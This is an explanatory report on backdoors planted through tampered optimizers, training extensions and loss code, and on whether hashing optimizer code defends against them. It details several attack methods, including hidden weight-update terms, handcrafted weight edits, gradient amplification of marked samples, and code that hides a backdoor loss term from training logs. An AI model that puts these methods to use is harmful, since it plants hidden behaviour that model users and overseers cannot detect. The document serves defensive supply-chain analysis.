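# Backdoors planted by a tampered optimizer, and whether a hash of its code can rule them out

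## Optimizers, backdoors and cryptographic hashes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, and the optimizer is the code that makes each one. The best-known optimizers are stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. Because the optimizer makes every correction, someone who alters it can shape the finished model without touching the training data. They might use this to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

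*Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, lists changes to the optimizer's code as one way to attack training, alongside corrupted data, corrupted randomness and direct edits to the model. A quick safeguard against this is to compute a cryptographic hash of the code before training begins. A hash is a short value that depends on every bit of a file. If it differs from a trusted reference value, somebody has changed the file, and training should not start.

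### One training step

A training step for a network that reads handwritten digits begins with a batch, perhaps 128 images with their correct labels. The program runs the images through the network to get predictions, and a loss function turns the predictions and labels into a single number, the loss, which is large when the predictions are bad. The program then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradient to move the weights in a direction that should lower the loss.

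*torch.optim* (2025) documents the optimizers in PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks. The basic training loop clears the old gradients, runs the model, computes the loss, computes the new gradients, and then calls the optimizer's `step()` function, which is the only call that changes any weights.

Plain SGD subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Most people add momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement. In the form that PyTorch's *SGD* documents, leaving out an optional variant by Nesterov, step $t$ is

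$$g_t = \nabla_\theta f_t(\theta_{t-1}) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$$

$$b_t = \mu\, b_{t-1} + (1-\tau)\, g_t$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \gamma\, b_t$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_t$ for the loss on the current batch and $\nabla_\theta f_t$ for its gradient. The learning rate $\gamma$ sets the step size, and the weight decay $\lambda$ pulls weights towards zero. The momentum buffer $b_t$ holds one number per weight. The momentum factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old buffer is kept, and the dampening $\tau$ (zero by default) reduces the new gradient's contribution. At the first step, the buffer equals the gradient.

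Suppose a single weight has gradients of 2 and then 1, with $\gamma = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.9$ and no weight decay or dampening. The first step lowers the weight by 0.2. At the second step, the momentum buffer is $0.9 \times 2 + 1 = 2.8$, so the weight falls by 0.28, whereas plain SGD would have lowered it by 0.1.

Some other frameworks multiply the gradient by the learning rate before adding it to the momentum buffer. The two methods give the same results while the learning rate is constant, but different results once it changes. The name "SGD with momentum" therefore covers several computations, so it is less specific than a hash, which identifies one exact file.

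Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

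In these formulas $g_t$ is the plain gradient, and every operation applies to each weight separately. The suggested stepsize $\alpha$ is 0.001. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ (0.9 and 0.999) control how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and $\epsilon$ ($10^{-8}$) prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training. The middle line corrects this, and the correction fades as training goes on because $\beta_1^t$, which means $\beta_1$ to the power $t$, shrinks toward zero.

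At the first step the corrected averages are exactly $g_1$ and $g_1^2$, so the ratio in the last line is plus or minus one, and nearly every weight moves by about 0.001 however small or large its gradient. Kingma and Ba show that later steps also stay roughly within $\alpha$. The largest step occurs when a weight's gradient was zero at every earlier step, and with the suggested settings that step is at most about $3.2\alpha$. This limit comes from the published formula. PyTorch's interface does not enforce it, so an edited copy of Adam could move a weight by any amount.

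### What the optimizer has to work with

A PyTorch program creates an optimizer by passing it the weights and some settings, such as the learning rate, which can differ from layer to layer. By the time `step()` runs, the optimizer can also read the gradients. It keeps state between steps, such as the momentum buffer in SGD or the two running averages in Adam. A program can save this state to a file and load it later to resume training.

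The optimizer does not normally receive the inputs or the labels, and `step()` is usually called without arguments. An attacker who tampers with the optimizer therefore has complete control over the weights but no examples from which to teach the network a trigger.

The restriction has gaps. A few algorithms, such as L-BFGS, need to evaluate the loss several times per step, so the program passes them a "closure", a function that reruns the model and returns the loss. PyTorch also allows hooks, user-written functions that run just before or after every step and receive the optimizer as an argument. A hook can change what happens at a step without changing the optimizer's own file. The limit on what `step()` receives is also only a convention of the interface. The optimizer runs inside the same program as the data loader and the model, so malicious code may search for them.

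"The code of Adam" covers several pieces of software, and a hash of one is no evidence about the others. PyTorch has one version that loops over the weights, one that processes them in groups, and one that fuses the arithmetic into a single operation on the graphics processor.

A graph optimizer is a different kind of program. The one in ONNX Runtime, which is software for running trained models, rewrites a model's computation to make it faster. It works out constant parts in advance, removes redundant operations and merges neighbouring ones, and is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *ORT Format Model Runtime Optimization* uses the term "graph optimizer" for this code.

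Some backdoor research concerns tools that compile or speed up a trained model, and it is easy to mistake for research on training optimizers. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) presents models that behave normally until an official, unmodified compiler processes them, after which a trigger works. The attack exploits tiny numerical deviations that compilation introduces. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026), the attacker likewise changes only the model's weights, and the backdoor appears once the victim switches on a genuine speed-up. Neither attack involves the optimizer that trained the model, so a hash of that optimizer's code cannot rule them out.

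### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) defines a backdoor as a mapping from a trigger to a payload, in a model that behaves normally on clean inputs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give a simple example in *BadNets*. They started with a digit-reading network that was 99.5% accurate. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary images. They added copies of some training images with the pixel switched on and a false label, then retrained the network.

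They repeated this for all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. On ordinary images the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time.

Researchers describe such results with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. An attacker needs both to be high, because a model with poor clean accuracy won't be used. Gu and colleagues reported the following figures for a second digit experiment, in which the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one, and for a road-sign detector that read stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them.

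| Task and trigger | Clean accuracy, honest model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each read as the next | 99.50% | 99.52% | 99.44% |
| Stop sign, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Stop sign, picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Stop sign, picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Two of the four backdoored models score slightly better than the honest one on ordinary images. The model backdoored with the bomb sticker scores almost three points lower, but a customer who paid someone else to train it has no honestly trained version to compare it with. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

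Attackers can also plant backdoors in language models during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites success rates above 90% for such attacks, with very little injected text. A backdoor can do more harm when the model can act. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, points out that a backdoor in an agent may affect which tools the agent uses, which commands it runs and what data it sends out.

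The trigger can be an ordinary attribute instead of an artificial mark. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give the example of a tampered training algorithm that makes a model misjudge everyone from one zip code. An ordinary test set might expose that backdoor if it included enough people from the area, but it would almost never contain a secret pixel pattern.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the functions in the *Secure Hash Standard* (2012) from NIST, the US standards institute, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Computing it for a source file takes a fraction of a second, and changing a single comma gives a completely different value.

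There are more possible files than possible hashes, so different files with the same hash must exist, but a hash still offers protection because they are hard to find. *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012) defines second-preimage resistance to mean that, given one file, it is computationally infeasible to find a different one with the same hash. This is the property that matters when an attacker has to match an existing file. For SHA-256 and a short file, the expected work is about $2^{256}$ trials, or roughly $10^{77}$. A billion machines, each testing $10^{15}$ files a second, would need more than $10^{45}$ years. The matching file would also have to be a working optimizer with a backdoor.

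Longer files weaken this a little. Dang's rule is that the strength in bits falls by the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. An attacker would therefore need $2^{246}$ trials for a 64-kilobyte source file and $2^{232}$ for a one-gigabyte file, both of which are still infeasible.

An attacker who writes both files has an easier job, because they can prepare a harmless optimizer and a tampered one with the same hash, let reviewers approve the harmless one, and ship the other. Collision resistance is the property that guards against this. For SHA-256, finding a collision is expected to take $2^{128}$ trials, or about ten million years on the same imaginary machines. By Dang's figures, the older SHA-1 offers fewer than 80 bits of collision resistance, and those machines would complete $2^{80}$ trials in about a second. The choice of hash function therefore matters most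 when the author of the code is a suspect.

A matching SHA-256 hash proves, for all practical purposes, that the file is identical to the one from which the reference hash was computed. It is no evidence that the reference file is free of malicious code or errors. A mismatch proves only that the files differ, possibly because of a harmless update. The reference hash must come from somewhere the attacker cannot write to. If it is stored on the same server as the optimizer, an intruder can replace both.

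A digital signature also identifies who approved the file. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a signature scheme as three algorithms. The first generates a public key and a secret key, the second uses the secret key to sign a message, and the third uses the public key to accept or reject the signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret key can forge a signature on a new message. In practice, the signer signs the file's hash. Dang lists three benefits of signing: evidence of origin, protection against alteration, and the signer's inability to deny the signature later.

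With digital signatures, someone who trains models can check many releases with one trusted public key, whereas bare hashes require a new trusted value for each release. However, the user must trust the holder of the secret key. If that person is dishonest, or a thief has copied the key, a tampered optimizer can carry a valid signature.

### Who might tamper with the optimizer

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues specify a threat model by what the attacker can do and what the attacker wants. Someone who tampers with an optimizer usually wants a backdoor that survives ordinary testing, but capabilities vary from one attacker to another.

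An outsider may replace a software package on its way to the user. *Agents of Chaos* lists repositories, package managers, registries and update mechanisms among the routes that compromised components take. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) warns that a single compromised dependency, a package on which other packages rely, can affect millions of installations. Such an attacker usually knows little about any particular victim. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) tamper with the code that computes the loss, and their attack works even though the attacker cannot change the training data, watch the code run or obtain the resulting model. A reference hash from the honest project is a strong defence against an outsider, because the substituted file cannot match it.

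Comparing hashes does not detect the tampering if the attacker is a maintainer of the project or has taken over its release process. The tampered file is then the official release, so its signature is genuine, its hash is the reference hash, and every user's copy matches it.

Insiders on the training cluster may have no reason to tamper with the optimizer, because they can plant a backdoor more directly. *TrojanTO* (2025), a paper on backdoors in decision-making models, describes a malicious employee with legitimate access to a company's weights who covertly trains them further on a small, specially made dataset. An insider who still chose to use the optimizer could swap its file after the hash check, or leave the file alone and edit the optimizer's saved state.

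A hired training provider has the most freedom to plant a backdoor. In the setup Gu and colleagues study, a customer sends a network design and training data to a provider, receives trained weights, and accepts them if accuracy on held-out data reaches a target. The provider can alter the data, choose the settings or write the weights by hand. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a bank that outsources a loan model to a startup. The startup keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by slightly changing the applicant's record, and the bank cannot distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. The provider also runs the hash check, so the customer has to trust the value it reports.

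### Sufficient against whom, and for what

Asking whether a hash check is "sufficient" leaves two things open: which of these attackers it has to stop, and what its user wants to conclude about the model. Four conclusions are easy to run together, and each asks for more than the one before:

1. The optimizer file was identical to the reference file at the moment of the check.
2. The optimizer that ran at every training step followed the published update rule.
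3. No backdoor entered the model through the optimizer.
4. The model has no backdoor.

A matching hash shows that the optimizer's code on disk is identical to the reference file, as long as the person relying on the hash trusts whoever computed it. To conclude that training used the intended update rule, that person must also assume that the reference file implements the rule correctly and that the code on disk is the code that ran. Ruling out a backdoor planted by the optimizer also requires assuming that nobody steered the unmodified code into planting one, for instance through its settings or saved state.

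No check on the optimizer alone can establish the fourth conclusion. Gu and colleagues planted their digit backdoors with false labels in the training data and didn't need to change the optimizer's code, so a hash check would have passed in all 90 cases. The third conclusion is the one worth arguing about, and whether it holds depends heavily on the attacker. A matching hash rules out a package swap by an outsider before the check. If the attacker is a hired provider, however, the customer cannot count on even the first conclusion without some independent way to learn what the provider's machines ran.

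## How a tampered optimizer can plant hidden behaviour

A tampered optimizer can set a network's weights to any values, including those of a backdoored model. Working out those values is difficult for the attacker because `step()` normally receives no inputs or labels. To get around this, the attacker can add a hidden term to each update that slowly moves the weights in a direction chosen in advance, or write chosen values directly into chosen weights. The attacker can also amplify the gradients of a few chosen samples so that ordinary training learns the backdoor from them, but some part of the malicious code has to recognise those samples.

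No published experiment appears to have replaced SGD or Adam with a tampered version and measured the resulting backdoor, in a language model or any other network. Researchers have tested tampering with the code around the optimizer. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using a malicious extension that changes gradients after the program computes them and before the optimizer uses them.

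### Adding a hidden term to the update

In the notation used for SGD above, a tampered update has one extra term, $h_t$:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \gamma\, b_t + h_t$$

The program normally computes the loss before it calls `step()`, so the hidden term does not affect the loss logged at that step. It affects later losses only if it changes the model's output on the training data.

Here is an invented example, which does not come from any experiment. A linear classifier decides on loan applications from three numbers. It computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$ and approves the loan if the score is positive. The third number is a field that nobody fills in, so it is zero in all the training and test data. Its weight $w_3$ starts at 0 and has the gradient

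$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_3} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\, x_3 = 0$$

Untampered SGD without weight decay leaves $w_3$ at 0. So does untampered Adam, because both of its running averages stay at zero when the gradient is zero. A tampered optimizer adds 0.01 to $w_3$ at every step, so the weight reaches 10 after 1,000 steps. This does not change the loss or the clean accuracy, because $w_3$ is multiplied by zero in the data used to measure them. But anyone who sets the third field to 1 adds 10 to their score.

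| Application | Honest model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| Third field is 0 | Score −4, rejected | Score −4, rejected |
| Third field is 1 | Score −4, rejected | Score 6, approved |

Weight decay would not prevent this. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step of plain SGD shrinks the weight by only 0.005%. After 1,000 steps, $w_3$ would be about 9.75 instead of 10. If the tampering then stopped, untampered training would need almost 14,000 more steps to halve $w_3$.

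The example is easy because the unused weight connects directly to the score. The corner pixel in Gu and colleagues' digit images is similar. It is dark in all ordinary images, so in a fully connected network the weights leading out of it get no gradient either. But those weights feed neurons in the middle of the network, so the attacker also needs a path from those neurons to the desired answer, through weights that ordinary images use. Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position, so no weight belongs to the corner pixel alone. In a language model, the closest match would be a token (a word or part of a word) that never occurs in the training text. Its entry in the model's input table gets no gradient, unless the model also uses that table to choose its output.

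For a deep network, the hidden terms usually have to add up to a change in many weights, but the change can be small. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) credits Garg and colleagues with first observing, in 2020, that backdoored weights exist close to the weights of a clean model. *Evil from Within* (2023), a paper on backdoors added by tampered hardware, describes a method that searches for a backdoor that alters as few weights as possible, then discards any alterations the backdoor does not need. A short list of changes is easier to hide in a source file than a second set of weights, and a tampered optimizer could apply a thousandth of each change at each of 1,000 steps.

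Such a list works only on the weights the attacker computed it for. If the victim is fine-tuning a public model (training it further on new data), the attacker can download the same starting weights and prepare the list in advance. If the victim starts from random weights, the attacker has no model to compute the changes from, and a prepared list would probably fail.

The nearest tested equivalent of a hidden term comes from federated learning, where many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines their weight changes into one update. A malicious participant's weight change acts as a hidden term in that update. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes the standard attack, in which the attacker trains a local copy to give a chosen answer on inputs containing a trigger, sometimes with a second objective that preserves its performance on clean data.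 The attacker then scales the weight change up to the largest size the server allows.

Later honest updates can undo a backdoor planted in this way. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes two methods attackers use to counter this. One is to inject the backdoor late in training, when honest updates have little effect. The other, called Chameleon, uses specially designed poisoned data to make the backdoor last after the attacker stops participating. A tampered optimizer needs such methods less because it runs at every step, including the last. But unlike a malicious participant, `step()` has no data from which to compute the change that plants the backdoor.

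Rahaman and colleagues tested a hidden term that needs no data. Late in training, their code added random noise to every gradient before the optimizer used it. This lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points, with a mean of 1.4, across nine combinations of network and image dataset. The noise did not plant a backdoor, which requires a change in a particular direction.

### Writing chosen weights directly

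An attacker with access to a trained model can find weight changes that plant a backdoor without further training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) first switch off one neuron at a time to find those the model can lose with little effect on accuracy. Among these, they select the neurons that respond most differently to images with and without the trigger. They then increase the weights leading into those neurons, to widen the difference, and strengthen the connections from them to the attacker's chosen answer.

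The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of objects and faces. The attack success rate was at least 96% in every case, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. The attack used only 50 to 250 sample images and took a few minutes on the simpler networks and an hour on the most complex one.

Hong and colleagues also adjust the network so that the altered neurons stay almost inactive on ordinary inputs. This keeps the gradients of the altered weights close to zero, as in the loan example, so further honest training barely changes those weights. After five epochs of fine-tuning (five passes through a clean dataset), the attack success rate fell by about 11%, compared with up to 16% for backdoors learned from poisoned data.

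These attackers edited finished models, but the last call to `step()` would give a tampered optimizer the same opportunity. Most training programs lower the learning rate over time, and the optimizer can read that rate, so malicious code could estimate when training is about to end. It could also monitor the gradients. The noise attack by Rahaman and colleagues mostly used shrinking gradients as its signal to start, and it began between 53% and 87% of the way through training.

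Choosing what to write is harder. Hong and colleagues needed sample images and repeated runs of the model to see how each neuron responded, and `step()` normally has access to neither. The attacker would have to prepare the edits in advance for a known public model, or write code that searches the rest of the program for the images and the model. Such code may not need to be part of the optimizer, since a malicious package elsewhere in the program can overwrite framework code.

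In a second attack by Rahaman and colleagues, the extension records the victim's training settings, such as the learning rate, and hides them in the language model's finished weights. It encodes 14 bits and spreads each one over 1,024 weights. In 57 runs on five language models with up to seven billion weights, the researchers recovered every bit, and the models' perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.0024. This shows that code running during training can alter chosen weights in a language model without a noticeable loss of quality, but the alterations only stored data and did not make the model respond to a trigger.

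### Changing the gradients through the loss, the data or the model

By the time the optimizer reads a gradient, the program has usually averaged it over the whole batch. For a batch of $B$ samples whose separate gradients are $g^{(1)}, \ldots, g^{(B)}$, the optimizer receives only

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g^{(i)}$$

A tampered optimizer can multiply the gradient $g$ by five, but it cannot pick out one image's contribution to it. Attacks that favour particular samples therefore act before the optimizer runs, while the program is still handling inputs and labels.

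Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2020 attack on loss code is an early example. Their attacker is in the reverse position to someone who tampers with an optimizer. The malicious loss code can read every input and label and can compute gradients, but it cannot apply them to the weights because it has no access to the optimizer.

For each batch, the malicious code computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m$. It then makes copies of the inputs, adds the trigger, gives them the attacker's labels, and computes a second loss $\ell_{m^*}$ on these copies. It returns a weighted sum of the two:

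$$\ell_{blind} = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*}$$

The genuine optimizer then reduces this sum, so it trains the network on both tasks. The attacker can add a third loss that helps the model get past backdoor detectors.

If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the network does not learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network does worse on its ordinary task. The best coefficients depend on the data and the model, neither of which the attacker can see. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore have the code set them during training, using the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm. The algorithm finds the nonnegative coefficients, adding up to one, that make the combined gradient as short as possible.

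Suppose the two losses have gradients at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3. The combined gradient is shortest when the coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1. A small step against this gradient lowers both losses at the same rate. With equal coefficients, the second loss would fall nine times as fast as the first.

The results covered several kinds of hidden behaviour:

| Ordinary task | Trigger and effect | Accuracy on ordinary task, before and after | Accuracy on hidden task, before and after |
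|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (ImageNet), trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern, labelled "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | One pixel, labelled "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene, labelled "hen" | 69.1%, 68.7% | 0%, 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns, digits added or multiplied | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
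| Counting faces | One pixel, identifies four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood", labelled positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

Any review that mentions the director triggers the film-review backdoor, so it needs no artificial mark. The face-counting backdoor makes the model do a different task, identifying people. Its success rate is the lowest in the table, but the original model was not designed to tell faces apart.

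On the two-digit task, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reached accuracies of 93% to 95% on the ordinary and hidden tasks by giving every loss the same fixed coefficient. Automatic balancing improved these accuracies by only 1.4 to 2.0 points. It mainly helps an attacker who cannot test a fixed setting on the victim's model beforehand.

Other attackers have targeted augmentation code, which makes random changes to training images, such as cropping them, so that the network learns from more varied examples. *Flareon* (2022) presents a small modification to this code that plants backdoors with motion-based triggers without changing the labels or the loss function. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) covers attacks that use simple image transformations, images made by a generative network, or methods that combine images. Only some of these attacks change labels. The paper also points out that developers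 often insert open-source augmentation code into their programs without inspecting it.

The closest experiment on language models tampers with the code that defines the model. Many open models come with custom code that users must run to load them. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid an attack in such code. While a victim fine-tunes the model on private text, the code looks for likely secrets, such as access keys and phone numbers. It assigns a special query to each secret and trains the model to answer that query with the secret. Once the victim puts the model online, the attacker sends the queries and collects the answers.

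The malicious code keeps the training log looking normal by adding to the loss a term whose value is always zero but whose gradient is not. The program reports only the ordinary loss, while the optimizer receives gradients for both the ordinary task and the backdoor task. A tampered optimizer would not need this trick, because it acts after the program has computed the loss.

Li and colleagues planted synthetic secrets in three datasets and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on them. The attacker recovered 98.4% of the secrets from a programming dataset, 100% from medical questions and 99.1% from emails. Scores on the ordinary tasks fell by less than 3%. The attack depended on training on each secret repeatedly. When the researchers prevented this in one medical test, recovery dropped from 99.75% to zero. Recovery also dropped to zero with DP-SGD, a version of SGD that limits how much any one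 example can affect the weights and adds noise. Li and colleagues say the attack also works on three other models, but their table still has placeholders for those results.

### Amplifying the gradients of marked samples

The main attack by Rahaman and colleagues needs very little poisoned data. The victim installs a package that promises faster training, and the package registers itself as a graph optimizer in ONNX Runtime. In that software's training mode, such an extension can read and change the gradients and the weights just before the real optimizer uses them. The attack also needs a partner, who gets at least one poisoned image into the training data. The partner and the extension share a secret number from which both can generate the same noise-like pattern. The attack then has four steps:

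1. The partner adds the trigger to an image, gives it the attacker's label, and lays the faint secret pattern over it.
2. During training, the extension checks every incoming image for the pattern.
3. When it finds the pattern, the extension subtracts it, so that the network learns to respond to the trigger and not to the pattern.
4. The extension stores the cleaned image, inserts it into later batches, and multiplies the gradients of those batches by 5.

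Because the secret pattern covers the whole image, it survives the random cropping and colour changes that are common in training. The extension detected between 92% and 96% of marked images after such changes. When the researchers hid the mark in the lowest bit of the pixel values, the extension detected at most 16%.

A factor larger than 5 would teach the backdoor faster, but the gradients might stand out. At 5, they stayed within the range of ordinary batches, and replaying the image provided the rest of the amplification. With Adam, scaling is less effective the more often it happens, because Adam divides by a running average of the gradient's size, so multiplying every gradient by 5 from the start would change almost nothing.

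Rahaman and colleagues tested two triggers. BadNet is a visible white square, and WaNet is a slight warping of the image that people do not notice. With a single poisoned image in the training data, the attack success rates were:

| Dataset | BadNet, without and with the extension | WaNet, without and with the extension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.3%, 97.2% | 3.2%, 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.2%, 94.7% | 1.2%, 96.1% |
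| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.1%, 92.9% | 1.2%, 92.0% |

These are averages over three runs with the ResNet-18 network. Two other networks gave success rates between 90% and 97%. Clean accuracy was within two points of that of a model without the backdoor. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of over 97% for all three datasets, but the detailed results support that figure only for CIFAR-10.

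The extension's advantage is less certain when more of the data is poisoned. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned and no extension, Rahaman and colleagues report a success rate of 68.7% for BadNet. Hong and colleagues poisoned between 5% and 20% of the same dataset and got at least 98%, including 100% on a ResNet-18 with a watermark as the trigger. The low baseline in the first study may exaggerate what the extension adds at high poisoning rates. This problem matters much less for the single-image result, since one poisoned image in a large dataset would probably have almost no effect without the extension.

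There is also a mistake in the arithmetic. Rahaman and colleagues calculate an "effective" share of poisoned data by multiplying the real share $p_0$ by the number of replays $k$ and the scaling factor $s$:

$$p_{\text{eff}} = p_0 \times k \times s$$

They use 200 replays and a factor of 5, which together multiply one image's share of the data by 1,000. They take that share to be 0.02% and arrive at 20%, the level they found sufficient for a reliable backdoor. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one image is 0.002% of the data and the effective share is 2%. Reaching 20% would take 2,000 replays. For the full ImageNet training set of 1,281,167 images, the same settings give less than 0.08%, and reaching 20% would take about 51,000 replays.

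The success rates are measurements, so this mistake does not change them, but it leaves unclear how many replays the attack needs. The design lets the extension increase the number for larger datasets, yet the description of the experiments gives 200 for the single-image case. Either the runs used more than 200 replays, or an effective share far below 20% is enough.

The experiment also does not closely match a tampered Adam, because the malicious code is a graph optimizer and the code that finally updates the weights is genuine. The attack relies on reading individual images and inserting extra ones into batches, which `step()` cannot normally do. ONNX Runtime's training mode also gives extensions an unusually full view of the computation. According to Rahaman and colleagues, a PyTorch extension has no comparable view, and malicious code would have to attach hooks to get the same information.

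Most of the experiments ran as Python scripts that imitated the extension. The researchers then built a real extension for ONNX Runtime and got identical success rates. The two versions used the same starting models, random seed and poisoned samples, and differed only in the software that ran the final stage of training. The identical results are good evidence that the attack works inside ONNX Runtime, but they are not an independent replication.

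The need for a partner is a real obstacle for an attacker, but a related attack works without one. Its extension contains a small detector for one kind of image, such as green cars, and changes the labels of those images during the last two epochs. The resulting models gave the attacker's chosen answer on 96% to 100% of the targeted images. The trigger is an ordinary property of the image, and nobody has to add poisoned data, but the code still needs access to the inputs and labels.

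All of these backdoor tests used image classifiers. The secret pattern works by changing pixel values very slightly, which has no direct equivalent in text because a token cannot change by a small amount. For language models, Rahaman and colleagues used a simpler method. At the end of normal training, the extension inserted pairs of questions and codewords into the training text, and training continued for one to three more epochs. For example, a question about a notebook entry then made the model answer "willow", which stood for a particular learning rate. The method worked on every model they tried, including one with seven billion weights. However, the inserted pairs made up 5% to 15% of the training text, far more than the single image that was enough for the classifiers.

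## The case for checking the optimizer's code by hash

Any edit to the optimizer's code changes its hash, whether the new code adds a hidden term to each update, overwrites weights at the last step or scales up some of the gradients. The person running the check doesn't need to know which method an attacker might choose or what the backdoor's trigger looks like.

Other defences depend on such knowledge, and attackers can design around them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this, as did Rahaman and colleagues. To get around SHA-256, an attacker would have to find a second file with the same hash, which is infeasible.

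The optimizer also suits this kind of check unusually well. Nobody can read all the text that trains a large language model, and its finished weights are billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Adam's update rule dates from 2014 and fits in three lines of mathematics, and a programmer can read all of PyTorch's implementation, which runs to several hundred lines. An untampered optimizer needs only the weights, the gradients, its settings and its own state, so code that opens files, searches the program for training images or treats the last step differently should stand out to a reviewer.

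Reviewing code is slow, but a hash lets people review one version carefully and rely on that review in every later training run. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) measured how long it takes to hash very large files, and its slowest rate for a published model was about 1.2 gigabytes a second. At that rate, hashing a five-gigabyte installation of PyTorch and its supporting libraries would add about four seconds to a training run that may last for weeks.

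### The procedure, from review to log

A team could carry out the check in five steps:

1. **Review one version.** People outside the training team read the optimizer's source code and compare it with the published update rule. They also run it on small cases with known answers, such as the two-step momentum example above. When a new version comes out, they need to read only the differences.
2. **Record the reference hashes.** The reviewers compute a SHA-256 hash of the package and of every file it installs. They store the hashes where the training team can read them but not change them.
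3. **Install only pinned packages.** pip, the standard installer for Python packages, has a hash-checking mode. It reads a list in which each line gives a package, an exact version and a hash, in the form `package==1.2.3 --hash=sha256:...`. The list must include every dependency, and pip stops if a hash is missing or wrong. The team should install prebuilt packages, because building one from source can bring in tools that the list does not cover.
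4. **Hash the installed files when each job starts.** pip checks the archive it downloads and does not look again, so it would miss a later edit. A Python package usually comes with its own list of file hashes, but someone who can edit the optimizer can edit that list too. The job should compare its files with the reviewers' hashes, on every machine that takes part.
5. **Log the result.** The log should link the hashes to the job and to the model it produced. If someone later finds malicious code in an approved version, the team can then identify every model trained with it.

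The list needs to cover far more than the optimizer's own file. Rahaman and colleagues built their malicious extension as a separate package, advertised as a way to speed up training. In hash-checking mode, pip would not install it until someone added its hash to the list, and a reviewer could then ask why the project needs it. Li and colleagues hid their attack in code that came with a model. Pip does not install such code, so the team has to add it to the reference hashes separately.

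*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the unsigned files in a release. Projects often sign a model's weights or its packaged programs but not its templates and settings, which people go on editing after the release. Signing the whole release, and verifying all of it when the model runs, prevents the attack.

Pinning takes regular work, because every update to every package requires a new hash. Few teams can review all their dependencies line by line, and for an unreviewed package a match shows only that nobody has changed it since the team recorded its hash. Even so, a team that had pinned an older version of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, would not have received the malicious releases of 2026.

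### What signatures and provenance records add

With traditional signatures, the developer has to protect a secret key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids this. As Meiklejohn and colleagues explain, the developer creates a single-use key pair and logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to that login. The developer signs the file's hash and sends the signature and certificate to a public log. The developer never needs the secret key again, so a thief would have to take over the developer's account instead.

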